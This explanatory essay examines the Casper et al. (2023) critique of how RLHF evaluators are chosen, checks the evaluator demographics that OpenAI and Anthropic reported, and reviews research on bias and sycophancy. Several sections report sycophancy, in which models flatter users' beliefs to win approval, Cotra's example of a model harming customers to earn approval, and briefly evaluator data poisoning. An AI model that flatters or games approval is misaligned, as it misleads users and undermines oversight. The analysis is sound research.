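# Unrepresentative Evaluators in RLHF: The Argument of Casper et al. (2023) and What Followed

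## What does the paper say about choosing the people who rate model outputs?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it mainly on language models, the systems behind chatbots, after those models have learned to predict text from the internet. By 2023 it was the standard way to turn a language model into an assistant, and GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2 were all trained with it. Developers have to choose the evaluators who judge the outputs, and these are often hired workers.

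*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* surveys more than 250 papers on what can go wrong with RLHF. Stephen Casper and 31 co-authors posted it in July 2023, and Transactions on Machine Learning Research published it later that year. Section 3.1.1 covers three kinds of evaluators who may steer a model wrongly: unrepresentative evaluators, evaluators with harmful opinions, and saboteurs.

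### From a judgment to a model's behaviour

RLHF has three steps. First, the language model produces two answers to the same prompt and an evaluator picks the better one. Evaluators make many thousands of these comparisons. Second, the developer trains a separate "reward model" to score answers in a way that predicts those picks. Third, the developer trains the language model (the "policy") to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from its original version.

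Suppose a prompt asks whether a city should raise its minimum wage. Answer A opens with the gains to low-paid workers and answer B opens with the jobs that might disappear. Both are accurate. Of 100 evaluators, 73 pick A. The usual statistical model, Bradley-Terry, sets the probability of picking A at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is an answer's score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). A gap of 1 gives 73%, so a reward model that fits these picks scores A one point above B, and the third step then makes answers like A more common. If only 27 of a different 100 evaluators picked A, the gap would be −1 and training would make answers like B more common. The data doesn't show whether the evaluators chose A for its clarity or for its politics.

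This description is now slightly out of date. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats RLHF as one part of a longer process called post-training, whose newest component is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Evaluators' opinions matter less for those tasks, such as writing code that has to pass tests, but no program can check an answer to the minimum-wage question.

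### Selecting and instructing evaluators

The first item in section 3.1.1 packs several claims into one paragraph, and they do not all have the same standing.

| Claim | Standing in the paper |
| --- | --- |
| RLHF at scale requires selecting and instructing evaluators | Plain fact about the method |
| Models became more politically biased after RLHF | Reported fact, from other researchers' studies |
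| What caused that bias | Hedged: the cause "remains unclear" |
| OpenAI selected evaluators for agreement with its researchers | Reported fact, from OpenAI's own account |
| That selection biased the preference data | Inference |
| The pools OpenAI and Anthropic reported differ from the general population | Reported figures, plus the authors' own comparison |
| Such demographics can cause implicit biases, which models amplify | Hedged ("can"), with support from earlier studies |
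| Instructions are a "second layer of arbitrary choice" | The authors' judgment |

Casper and colleagues say the cause of the model's political bias is unclear. They don't quite claim that an odd pool of evaluators produced it, though a quick reading of the paragraph can give that impression. They do claim that if a company keeps the evaluators who agree with its researchers, the data will lean towards the researchers' judgments. That is close to true by construction, but it doesn't establish how far the data will lean or whether the lean has anything to do with politics.

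The item's title names two aims that can conflict, finding representative humans and getting quality feedback from them. Checking evaluators' answers against the researchers' own helps catch people who are careless or misread the task, but it also removes people who understand the task and disagree with the researchers. A stricter check may therefore produce cleaner data from a narrower group of people.

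A bigger gap is that the item compares the pools with the "general population" without specifying whom evaluators should represent. They could represent the adults of one country, the adults of the world, the people who use the product, or the people its answers affect. A pool in proportion to the world's adults would contain few Americans, so it would be very unlike the customers of a product sold mostly in the United States. A pool's difference from the general population is therefore a fault only if someone has named the population it should match and explained why.

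The usual formal model of RLHF leaves out the choice of evaluators. It represents a piece of feedback as y = f(H, x, ε), where H is a single human, x is an example and ε is noise, so it treats a disagreement on principle between two evaluators as noise. In Appendix A, Casper et al. replace the single human with a distribution of people, ΔH, from which the developer draws evaluators. Choosing a pool of evaluators then means choosing ΔH. Calling that pool unrepresentative requires a second distribution to compare it with, which the appendix doesn't supply.

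The remark about instructions extends the concern from who the evaluators are to what the developer tells them to judge. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the decisions involved: which criteria evaluators should apply, whether they give a yes or no, a ranking or free text, and how to word the request. Any of these could change the picks in the minimum-wage example. Most of the same hundred people might pick one answer when asked to prefer the more balanced one, and the other when asked to prefer the more helpful one. In that case, even a perfectly representative pool would not alone determine what the reward model learns.

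### Harmful opinions and flattery

The second item is that some evaluators have harmful biases and opinions, and a model trained on their approval may pander to those views. The item does not distinguish between two ways an evaluator's opinion can affect a model's output.

A model can absorb its evaluators' views. If most evaluators favour a higher minimum wage, the finished model leans that way for every user, including users who disagree. Evaluators can also reward agreement with whoever asked the question, in which case the finished model leans towards each user's own view on the minimum wage. This is called sycophancy.

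Sycophancy and opinions absorbed from evaluators are easy to confuse in training because the person who writes a prompt sometimes also judges the answer, and in those cases agreeing with the user is agreeing with the evaluator. After training, a developer can separate the two by asking the model the same question with and without a statement of the user's opinion. If the developer replaces progressive evaluators with conservative ones, an absorbed opinion should also change, while sycophancy should persist as long as the new evaluators like being agreed with too.

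The paper relies for its idea of pandering on Cotra's essay *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, which compares training a powerful model to an eight-year-old heir hiring an adult to run a trillion-dollar company. One kind of candidate, the "sycophant", does whatever makes the child happy in the short term. Cotra's examples are more drastic than flattery. A financial-advice model that earns approval by making its customers money might put them into Ponzi schemes, since the returns look excellent for a while. The argument requires only that evaluators be fallible, so the problem would remain even if they were all decent people and representative as a group.

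Sycophancy also appears in models that have had no RLHF, and Casper and colleagues write that the extent to which RLHF causes it "remains unclear". Later work has clarified this somewhat.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, published three months after the survey, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness preference data on 23 features, then fitted a regression to predict which response the evaluator had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6%, and evaluators also tended to prefer truthful responses. When the researchers optimized responses against the preference model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.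 These results support only a partial role for evaluators' judgments in causing sycophancy.

How can a small preference grow in training? Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked this out formally. Take a prompt in which the user believes something false, and let p be the share of the starting model's answers that endorse the belief. Under light optimization, that share changes by roughly

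β × p(1 − p) × (average reward of endorsing answers − average reward of correcting answers),

where β is the strength of the optimization. With p = 0.5, β = 0.5 and a reward gap of 0.4, endorsement rises by about five percentage points. If the starting model almost never endorses the belief, say p = 0.02, the same gap adds less than half a point. Optimization on this account amplifies a tilt that is already in the reward, and where the reward comes from human comparisons, the tilt comes from the evaluators. Under heavier optimization the averages stop being a safe guide, because a few endorsing answers with extremely high scores can reverse the sign. In their experiments Shapira and colleagues found such reward gaps to be common.

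Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five open model lineages, from base models (before any post-training) to released versions. They first put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" in front of a multiple-choice question. Base models already shifted towards the claim, and shifted further when it came from a professor than from someone unreliable. In a second test, they objected after the model had answered, without giving a reason or an alternative. The base models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained checkpoint dropped correct answers more often than its base did.

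Whether RLHF causes sycophancy is probably two questions, because deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining, while giving way to an objection arises later. Even the second behaviour isn't clearly caused by evaluators, since some of the post-trained checkpoints had only been through supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates sample answers and nobody compares outputs. The models were also small, at 7 to 8 billion parameters, and it's hard to know how far the result applies to the largest ones.

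The third item in section 3.1.1 is data poisoning, in which a malicious evaluator gives false preferences in order to plant bad behaviour in the model.

### Why the authors call all this tractable

Casper and colleagues label all three items "tractable", meaning that better methods could address them within RLHF. Solving a "fundamental" problem, by contrast, would need "a method that is no longer a form of RLHF". The labels don't indicate how hard or expensive a solution would be, or whether anybody has found one.

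Casper et al. also call the distinction "soft" and some cases marginal. Careless mistakes by evaluators, for example, count as tractable because better working conditions and quality checks would reduce them, even though nobody will ever eliminate them.

Appendix B gives a reason for each label, generally in a sentence or two. It proposes the same remedy for unrepresentative evaluators and for evaluators with harmful opinions, which is "studying and improving the selection and training of evaluators". For poisoning, it proposes better selection plus quality assurance. The label is best read as a prediction that the remedy will work, because the appendix cites no developer who has tried it and no experiment in which it worked.

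The forecast for the second item looks doubtful by the paper's own reasoning. Elsewhere in the appendix, the authors classify the problem that "humans can be misled, so their evaluations can be gamed" as fundamental because, they argue, nobody can fully overcome human fallibility, especially when optimization pushes a model to exploit it. Cotra's version of sycophancy fits that description at least as well as it fits "harmful biases and opinions". Better selection of evaluators could plausibly keep a model from absorbing harmful opinions, but it would do much less to prevent flattery. In a separate part of the paper, the authors also classify as fundamental the problem that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society.

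The later version of the paper, which adds a pointer to Appendix B, states that fundamental problems "could be fully addressed with RLHF". Taken literally, this removes the distinction between fundamental and tractable problems. The word "not" is almost certainly missing, because the next sentence tells developers to avoid these problems or compensate for them by other means, and Casper et al. write in the closing discussion that RLHF cannot fully solve them. Casper (2023), in a summary with the same title for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also writes that some problems "cannot fully be solved".

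### What the authors ask developers to disclose

In section 5, Casper et al. list details that companies should share with the public or with auditors when they use RLHF for high-stakes or safety-critical applications. One is how the company selected and trained its evaluators, which would help outsiders judge the risk that those evaluators are "malicious, unrepresentative, or incapable". Others are quality checks, consistency between evaluators, and whether the reward model treats disagreement as noise. The list doesn't include the wording of the instructions, unless "trained" covers it, which is odd given the earlier remark about arbitrary choice.

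In the same section, Casper et al. object to recruiting people simply because they are available or cheap, on the grounds that this is unfair to the workers. They propose no rules and describe specific policy as beyond their scope. Developers have so far met the request unevenly. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* finds that their technical reports often give only partial or implicit reasons for choices such as whom to recruit, and sometimes give none.

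## How did OpenAI and Anthropic choose their evaluators, and do the paper's figures hold up?

Casper and colleagues took their account of evaluators from two papers that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2022. Most of their numbers match those papers. But the OpenAI figures come from a survey that only 19 people answered, and the Anthropic figures are a misleading comparison of two groups of workers.

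### OpenAI's screening test

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its GPT-3 language model into InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling firm. They ranked the model's responses to about 33,000 training prompts, an average of more than 800 each. To save money, OpenAI assigned most comparisons to only one contractor each.

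OpenAI wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful outputs. It assessed candidates in four ways:

- **Flagging sensitive text.** Researchers labelled a set of prompts and responses for anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent and political content. They then measured how often each candidate agreed with their labels.
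- **Ranking responses.** Candidates ranked several responses to a customer's prompt by overall quality, and researchers measured agreement with their own rankings.
- **Writing.** Candidates wrote answers to delicate prompts, and researchers marked each answer from 1 to 7.
- **Knowledge of different groups.** Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

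OpenAI looked for 75% agreement on flagging and ranking, and an average mark of 6 for writing. These were "soft cutoffs", and the researchers made the final choice subjectively.

In asking candidates for 75% agreement with its researchers, OpenAI was asking for about as much as researchers reach among themselves, if ranking InstructGPT's responses was about as hard as comparing summaries. In an earlier project on summarizing text, researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree on about half of all pairwise choices.

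So Casper and colleagues are right that OpenAI selected evaluators for agreement with its researchers, but it's less clear that this had much to do with politics. A candidate can flag a text about the minimum wage as political without sharing the researchers' view on the minimum wage. Sharing the researchers' opinions could have helped candidates on the ranking test, but probably on few prompts. In the data that trained the reward model, about 8% of prompts asked for opinionated content and about 1% for a moral judgment. If the screening prompts had a similar mix, most of the agreement was about things like whether a story was any good.

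Even 8% could matter near the cutoff, though. A candidate who agreed with the researchers on 75% of the ordinary prompts and none of the opinionated ones would score 69%. But the screening doesn't seem to have produced an unusually uniform group. The contractors who passed agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons, while a separate group that OpenAI hired without screening agreed on 77%.

Casper and colleagues leave out the question about cultural groups, which has the opposite effect from the agreement tests. Ouyang and colleagues write that, for legal reasons they don't specify, they "can't hire contractors based on demographic criteria", so OpenAI asked candidates what they knew about different groups instead of which groups they belonged to. This is a weak substitute, since people can overestimate how well they understand a group they don't belong to. A company also can't use the answers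 to match its pool to the proportions of any population.

### Whom OpenAI thought it was aligning to

OpenAI's Ouyang and colleagues call these contractors "clearly not representative" of the people who would use the model or be affected by it. They kept the group small to make it easier to communicate closely with contractors who were doing the task full-time.

They also list other people whose preferences shaped the model. The researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts, and they weren't representative either. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, so it leaned towards people in the employees' networks.

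When collecting training data, OpenAI told contractors to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A contractor who followed both sets of instructions could rank the same two responses in opposite orders. This is an example of the "second layer of arbitrary choice" that Casper and colleagues describe.

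### Half Filipino and Bangladeshi?

Casper and colleagues write that OpenAI reported working with "roughly 50% Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals". The figure comes from a voluntary, anonymous survey of OpenAI's contractors. Of the 19 who responded, 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American. Seven other nationalities accounted for 5% each.

These percentages best fit 18 answers to the nationality question: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of the other seven countries. Filipinos and Bangladeshis would then make up eight of the 18, or 44%.

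Eight out of 18 gives only an imprecise estimate of the share in the whole workforce. If the 18 were a random sample from a very large workforce, the 95% confidence interval (by the Wilson method) would run from about 25% to 66%. The workforce was only about 40 people, so the survey covered nearly half of it, and correcting for this narrows the interval to roughly 29% to 61%.

But the 18 weren't a random sample, because contractors chose whether to respond. If there were exactly 40 contractors, the nationalities of 22 are missing, so the true share who were Filipino or Bangladeshi could be anywhere from 20% (if none of those 22 were) to 75% (if all of them were).

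"Roughly 50%" is therefore possible, but so is a third. Even the lowest possible figure is several times the share of Filipinos and Bangladeshis in the world's population, which is less than 4%. The survey shows that the pool was unlike the world's population, but it is too imprecise to establish the pool's actual makeup.

The age figure has the same weakness. Nine of the 19 respondents (47.4%) were between 25 and 34, which Casper and colleagues reasonably round to 50%. They don't mention education, though the pool may have been more unusual in that respect, since 17 of the 19 had at least an undergraduate degree.

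Some of the categories are also rough. Ouyang and colleagues say that their contractors "mostly come from the US or Southeast Asia", but only seven of the 18 are Filipino or American, so the description is accurate only if Bangladesh counts as Southeast Asia. The ethnicity results list no South Asian category, and ten people identified as Southeast Asian, so some of the Bangladeshis probably picked that as the nearest option.

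Finally, the survey's percentages count each respondent equally, regardless of how many rankings they did. If a few contractors did much of the ranking, their nationalities would influence the reward model more than the percentages suggest.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic started with workers in the United States on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace that pays people per task for small online jobs. The workers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read those workers' conversations and kept the workers whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They also hired people on Upwork after similar light vetting.

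This gave Anthropic a group of around 30 "select" workers, about half from each platform. But in a typical week the MTurk workers supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons, because they took on more tasks and their pay rewarded speed. So about 15 people in the United States made most of the select group's judgments.

Bai and colleagues state that they "did not filter workers based on agreement". They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also judge responses better, and writing was easier to check than judgment. When they later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers', the two agreed only about 63% of the time. That is well below OpenAI's cutoff, but the tasks differed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

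They also had trouble using agreement as a measure of quality. When they asked crowdworkers to review each other's conversations, people who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. As conversations became more sophisticated, it became harder to say which response was better. A company that screened workers by these scores would risk losing those who raise difficult topics.

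The agreement-based selection effect therefore applies to OpenAI and not to Anthropic. Casper and colleagues attribute it only to OpenAI, but a reader could easily mistake it for a general fact about RLHF. Anthropic's method favored fluent writers with time to do many tasks. Anthropic also tried MTurk's general and international workers and found their data considerably worse, though this impression came from spot-checks rather than a systematic study. Its decision to stay with American workers on MTurk probably shaped the pool more than any judgment about an individual's writing.

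### Which workers were 68% white?

According to Casper and colleagues, Anthropic reported "hiring 68% white population from an initial evaluator population of 82% white individuals". Both percentages are in Anthropic's paper. Nineteen of the 28 select workers who answered a demographic survey were white (67.9%), as were 94 of 115 general MTurk workers (81.7%).

The sentence connects the figures incorrectly. The 115 general workers were a second group of evaluators, not an initial pool from which Anthropic hired the 28 select workers. Anthropic mostly gave the general workers "red-team" tasks, in which they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the worse of two. About half of the select workers came from Upwork and had never been part of the MTurk population. The figures therefore don't show Anthropic hiring a less white group from a whiter one.

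| | OpenAI contractors | Anthropic select workers | Anthropic general workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey respondents | 19 | 28 | 115 |
| White | 6 (32%) | 19 (68%) | 94 (82%) |
| Women | 8 of 18 (44%) | 13 (46%) | 60 (52%) |
| Aged 25–34 | 9 (47%) | 11 (39%) | 29 (25%) |
| Aged 55 or over | 1 (5%) | 0 (0%) | 18 (16%) |
| With a degree | 17 (89%) | 20 (71%) | 74 (64%) |

(OpenAI published only percentages, so its counts here are the whole numbers that fit them.)

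The figure for Anthropic's select workers is much more reliable than those in OpenAI's survey, because 28 of about 30 people answered. It could still misrepresent who produced the data, because the MTurk half of the group did most of the work. If that half was 82% white, like the general MTurk workers, the Upwork half would be about 54% white, and white workers would have made about 77% of the comparisons, not 68%.

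Casper and colleagues add that Anthropic's evaluators seem closer to the general population on other dimensions, such as sex. That is true of sex but not of age, since none of the select workers who responded was 55 or older. How representative the evaluators are by race depends on the comparison population, because 68% is far from the white share of the world's population but much nearer to that of the United States.

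### How a small survey became a fact about OpenAI

Casper and colleagues gave the OpenAI percentages without saying how many people had answered. Later writers have presented the figures as even more certain. In *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an analysis of how training makes chatbots persuasive, Lodoen and Orchard (2025) write that OpenAI's annotators "are predominantly Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals" and put the share at "50% of all crowd workers". They cite a later paper by Arzberger and colleagues rather than OpenAI's own.

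Lodoen and Orchard treat eight people who answered a question about one project as half of a company's workforce, and they report a 2022 result in the present tense. They also say that OpenAI chose annotators who had a high rate of agreement with each other, at 76%, but Ouyang and colleagues describe screening for agreement with the researchers.

The error only slightly weakens Lodoen and Orchard's argument that users can't see whose judgments shaped a chatbot's answers. But it could lead readers to believe they know who trains ChatGPT, which they can't learn from the 2022 survey.

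### Who evaluates today's models?

Casper and colleagues asked developers to disclose how they select and train evaluators. The best available check on whether companies do anything like this is a yearly scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Twelve of these concern how a company acquired its training data, and three of the twelve concern data that people produced specially for the model. Those three cover the main sources of that data, the instructions the company gave, and the workers' pay, location and legal protections.

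| Company | Model | Points out of 12 for data acquisition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 4 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 3 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 1 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 0 |

OpenAI's total means it met at most one of the three indicators about human-made data, though the totals don't show which points a company earned. Mistral, xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney met none of the three. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* says xAI and Midjourney "share no information about the data used to build their models".

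OpenAI scored only one point, although its 2022 paper had named the hiring platforms, described the screening, printed excerpts from the instructions and reported where the contractors came from. OpenAI prepared its own submission to the Index, so the low score isn't due to outsiders missing a document. Anthropic didn't submit a report, and Wan and colleagues compiled one from public sources.

Disclosure seems to be getting worse overall. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell by 17 points in a year, to 41 out of 100, and the share of companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%. Some of the fall in scores may be due to changes in the Index, whose designers replaced more than half of the indicators and made several others stricter.

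Even from a high score, outsiders couldn't tell whether a company's evaluators resembled any population. IBM earned all twelve points for data acquisition, but none of the three indicators on human-made data covers how a company selected its workers, what their demographics were or what opinions they held.

The companies that supply this labour have also changed. Wan and colleagues note that Turing and Mercor have entered the business and that Meta made a major acquisition of Scale AI, which had supplied some of InstructGPT's contractors. If developers now rely more on paid specialists than on general crowdworkers, today's evaluators may be even more educated than the people in the 2022 surveys. Neither those surveys nor the Index's scores can show whether that has happened.

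## Do evaluators' views reach the reward model and the finished model?

A reward model usually learns from all the evaluators' votes together, with no record of who cast them. The mix of evaluators can therefore matter only by changing how many votes each answer gets, but a small change in the votes can greatly change the finished model.

### How pooled votes become a reward

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an evaluator prefers answer X to answer Y with probability σ(d), where d is the gap between their rewards. Suppose a share p of the pool's votes goes to X. Training looks for the d that minimizes the average prediction error,

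−p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d)).

The slope of this expression with respect to d is σ(d) − p, so the minimum lies where σ(d) = p, which gives

d = ln(p/(1 − p)).

For example, evaluators in group A might prefer X 80% of the time and those in group B 30% of the time. If group A casts 70% of the votes, then p = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65 and the reward gap is 0.62. If each group casts half the votes, p is 0.55 and the gap is 0.20.

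The developer then trains the language model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty of strength β for departing from the original model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the exact solution to this problem. The probability of each answer is its original probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The odds of X against Y therefore grow by a factor of e^(d/β), which equals (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). (A smaller β here means heavier optimization, the reverse of β in the sycophancy formula by Shapira and colleagues.)

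With β = 0.1, the results are:

| Group A's share of votes | p | Reward gap | Odds of X multiplied by | Final share of X, if X and Y start equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 488 | 99.8% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.20 | 7 | 88% |
| 30% | 0.45 | −0.20 | 0.13 | 12% |

When X wins 65% of the votes, the model almost always gives X. Cutting group A's share of the votes from 50% to 30% changes X from the usual answer to a rare one, because X loses its majority once that share falls below 40%. With β = 1, a model that started out equally likely to give either answer would give X as often as evaluators voted for it, which is 65%, 55% or 45% of the time.

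If the two groups agree, p is the same for any mixture of them. So a pool can be very unlike the general population and still produce the same model as a representative pool, as long as the traits that set it apart don't affect how people vote.

Real training differs from this derivation. A reward model rarely gets enough votes on one pair of answers to learn p. OpenAI, for instance, got only one contractor's opinion on most comparisons. The reward model therefore has to generalize from other prompts, where the groups may differ less or in another direction. Developers also stop training before the policy reaches the exact solution, and a real model chooses among countless possible answers, not just two. The derivation assumes that the reward model is unbiased before training on any votes, which is false.

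### The studies that the paper cites

Casper and colleagues cite two studies for their claim that RLHF made ChatGPT models more politically biased. One compares models with and without tuning on human feedback but doesn't include ChatGPT. The other tests ChatGPT but doesn't compare it with a version from before RLHF.

The first is *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), who gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research opinion surveys. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the answers with the answers 60 groups of Americans gave. A perfect match scores 1. The score falls as more probability would have to move, or move further along the answer scale, to make the two sets of answers match.

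| Model | Tuned on human feedback | Match with very conservative people | Match with moderates | Match with liberals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI davinci | No | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.774 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-003 | Yes | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.721 |
| AI21 j1-grande | No | 0.805 | 0.810 | 0.786 |
| AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta | Yes | 0.778 | 0.804 | 0.788 |

The untuned davinci matched liberals and very conservative people almost equally well, while text-davinci-003 matched liberals better by 0.06. But text-davinci-003 matched every ideological group worse than davinci did, and the drop was smallest for liberals.

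Part of the reason is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. For example, it expressed over 99% approval of Joe Biden, more than one would find among actual Democrats. The formula above gives this kind of exaggeration when β is small.

Santurkar and colleagues describe AI21's tuned model as similar to the untuned ones, but their scores show that it shifted towards liberals, relative to very conservative people, about half as much as OpenAI's did. These are not clean before-and-after comparisons. The companies had published incomplete descriptions of their models, so j1-grande may already have had some tuning, and davinci and text-davinci-003 may differ in more than human feedback.

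OpenAI's tuned models best matched the views of liberal, well-educated and high-income groups. Santurkar and colleagues note that these groups resemble the contractors in the InstructGPT survey, many of whom were young and had degrees. But they warn against inferring the views of OpenAI's evaluators from this, because the company's production data and workforce aren't public. The comparison is also limited because all 60 groups consist of people in the United States, so a contractor living in Bangladesh belongs to none of them. It's also hard to see why freelance contractors would pull a model towards the views of Americans earning over $100,000.

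In the second study, *The political ideology of conversational AI*, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023) gave ChatGPT 630 political statements from German and Dutch voting-advice websites and the Political Compass, an online test. ChatGPT's answers agreed most with the Greens in both countries, at 72% in Germany. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), which examines how researchers run such tests, reports that Hartmann and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5 and that their prompts forced it to choose from fixed options. Hartmann and colleagues leave the cause open and suggest three possibilities: text from the web, the human trainers, and OpenAI's content filters.

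There was decent evidence in 2023 that ChatGPT leaned left, and some evidence that OpenAI's tuning had moved earlier models in that direction. Later models have also leaned left. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), AI judges classified chatbots' replies in real political conversations as mostly liberal, though Grok's were more mixed.

Casper and colleagues claim that evaluators' demographics can cause implicit biases "that models then amplify during training", and cite two papers on hiring led by Andi Peng, a co-author of the survey. In *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had over 4,900 people each choose four of eight fictional job candidates. Showing equal numbers of male and female candidates removed the gender bias for some jobs but not for others, such as nannies, and male and female participants sometimes chose differently. This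 supports the idea that judgments can depend on who makes them, but the researchers didn't train a model on those choices.

Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, trained models on biographies and people's real occupations rather than on evaluators' judgments. They then gave the models' recommendations to people who were picking out members of an occupation, such as surgeons, from a list. Without help, people were 6 percentage points better at recognizing male surgeons than female ones, a gap that wasn't statistically significant. Recommendations from a simple word-counting model widened the gap to 16 points, while those from a neural network narrowed it to 3. The study shows models influencing people, whereas Casper and colleagues describe people influencing models, and one of the two models reduced bias. The pooled-vote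 formula supports the claim of amplification better than either citation does.

### Whose feedback makes a difference?

While developing InstructGPT, OpenAI split its evaluators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted those groups' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the fifth group's choices with 69.6%. Both figures are close to the rate at which evaluators agreed with one another, so there was little room for higher accuracy. Contractors OpenAI hired without screening preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as strongly as screened contractors did.

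These results are good evidence that the reward models learned more than the quirks of particular people. But they can't show whether the whole pool shared a bias. The fifth group had passed the same screening as the other four, and a bias common to all five would have helped the reward models predict the fifth group's choices. Even the unscreened contractors came from the same two hiring firms. OpenAI also didn't report dividing the evaluators by politics or nationality, and most of the prompts had nothing to do with either.

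A more direct test is to train otherwise identical models on different people's feedback. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Everyone rated answers from the same set of 1,761 gender-related prompts and responses for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as more emotionally aware than liberals did.

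The researchers then fine-tuned seven models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results:

| Feedback compared | Quality scored | Difference in score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Compared with no fine-tuning, training on everyone's ratings cut toxicity by 0.242 and raised emotional awareness by 0.083. The choice between women's and men's feedback changed toxicity by about a seventh as much as this training did, and the choice between liberals' and conservatives' feedback changed emotional awareness by more than half as much.

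The experiment by Ali and colleagues is the best evidence that evaluators' identity can affect a finished model, but it has two limits. It used direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, so it skipped the middle step of RLHF. It also found that a model trained on liberals' feedback showed more emotional awareness, but it measured tone, not political opinions such as views on the minimum wage.

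The differences also come from comparing pools made up entirely of one group. Raising the liberal share of a pool from 50% to 70% should have a smaller effect, perhaps a fifth as large if the effect is proportional to the share. Evaluators within each group disagreed a lot, so "the liberal view" of an answer is only a rough average.

I expect the automatic judge also matters. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but if its judgments of emotional awareness are closer to those of white liberals, models trained on white liberals' feedback would score higher partly for that reason.

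### What open reward models favour

Companies seldom let outsiders examine their reward models, so researchers have mostly studied ones that anybody can download. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven of them on 493 of the Pew questions. Each model scored every possible answer. Elle converted the scores into probabilities and compared them with the answers of the same 60 groups.

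How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. But the ranking of the groups was fairly consistent across reward models, with an average correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean identical rankings). The best matches were people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked well.

This is nearly the reverse of what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's tuned models, and much closer to their results for untuned models, which best matched people with low incomes. The developers of these seven reward models may have used different kinds of evaluators from OpenAI's, or the reward models may have kept opinions from the language models they started as. Converting reward scores into probabilities could also explain the difference, because it can spread the probabilities quite evenly over the answers, which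 would favour any group whose members disagree among themselves. Elle measured the leanings but did not trace them to evaluators, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied dialect instead of opinion in *Rejected Dialects*. They used software to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, from mainstream American English into African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. After translation, the 17 reward models they tested were on average 4 percentage points less accurate at picking the better response, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. All 17 also scored the mainstream versions higher.

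Clumsy translation may explain some of that. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six reward models scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, nine scored the African American Language versions higher, and two showed no clear difference. The loss of accuracy could still mean worse service for people who write in the dialect. But Mire and colleagues didn't test whether the evaluators caused that loss, and a shortage of the dialect in pretraining text could also cause it.

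### Values from pretraining

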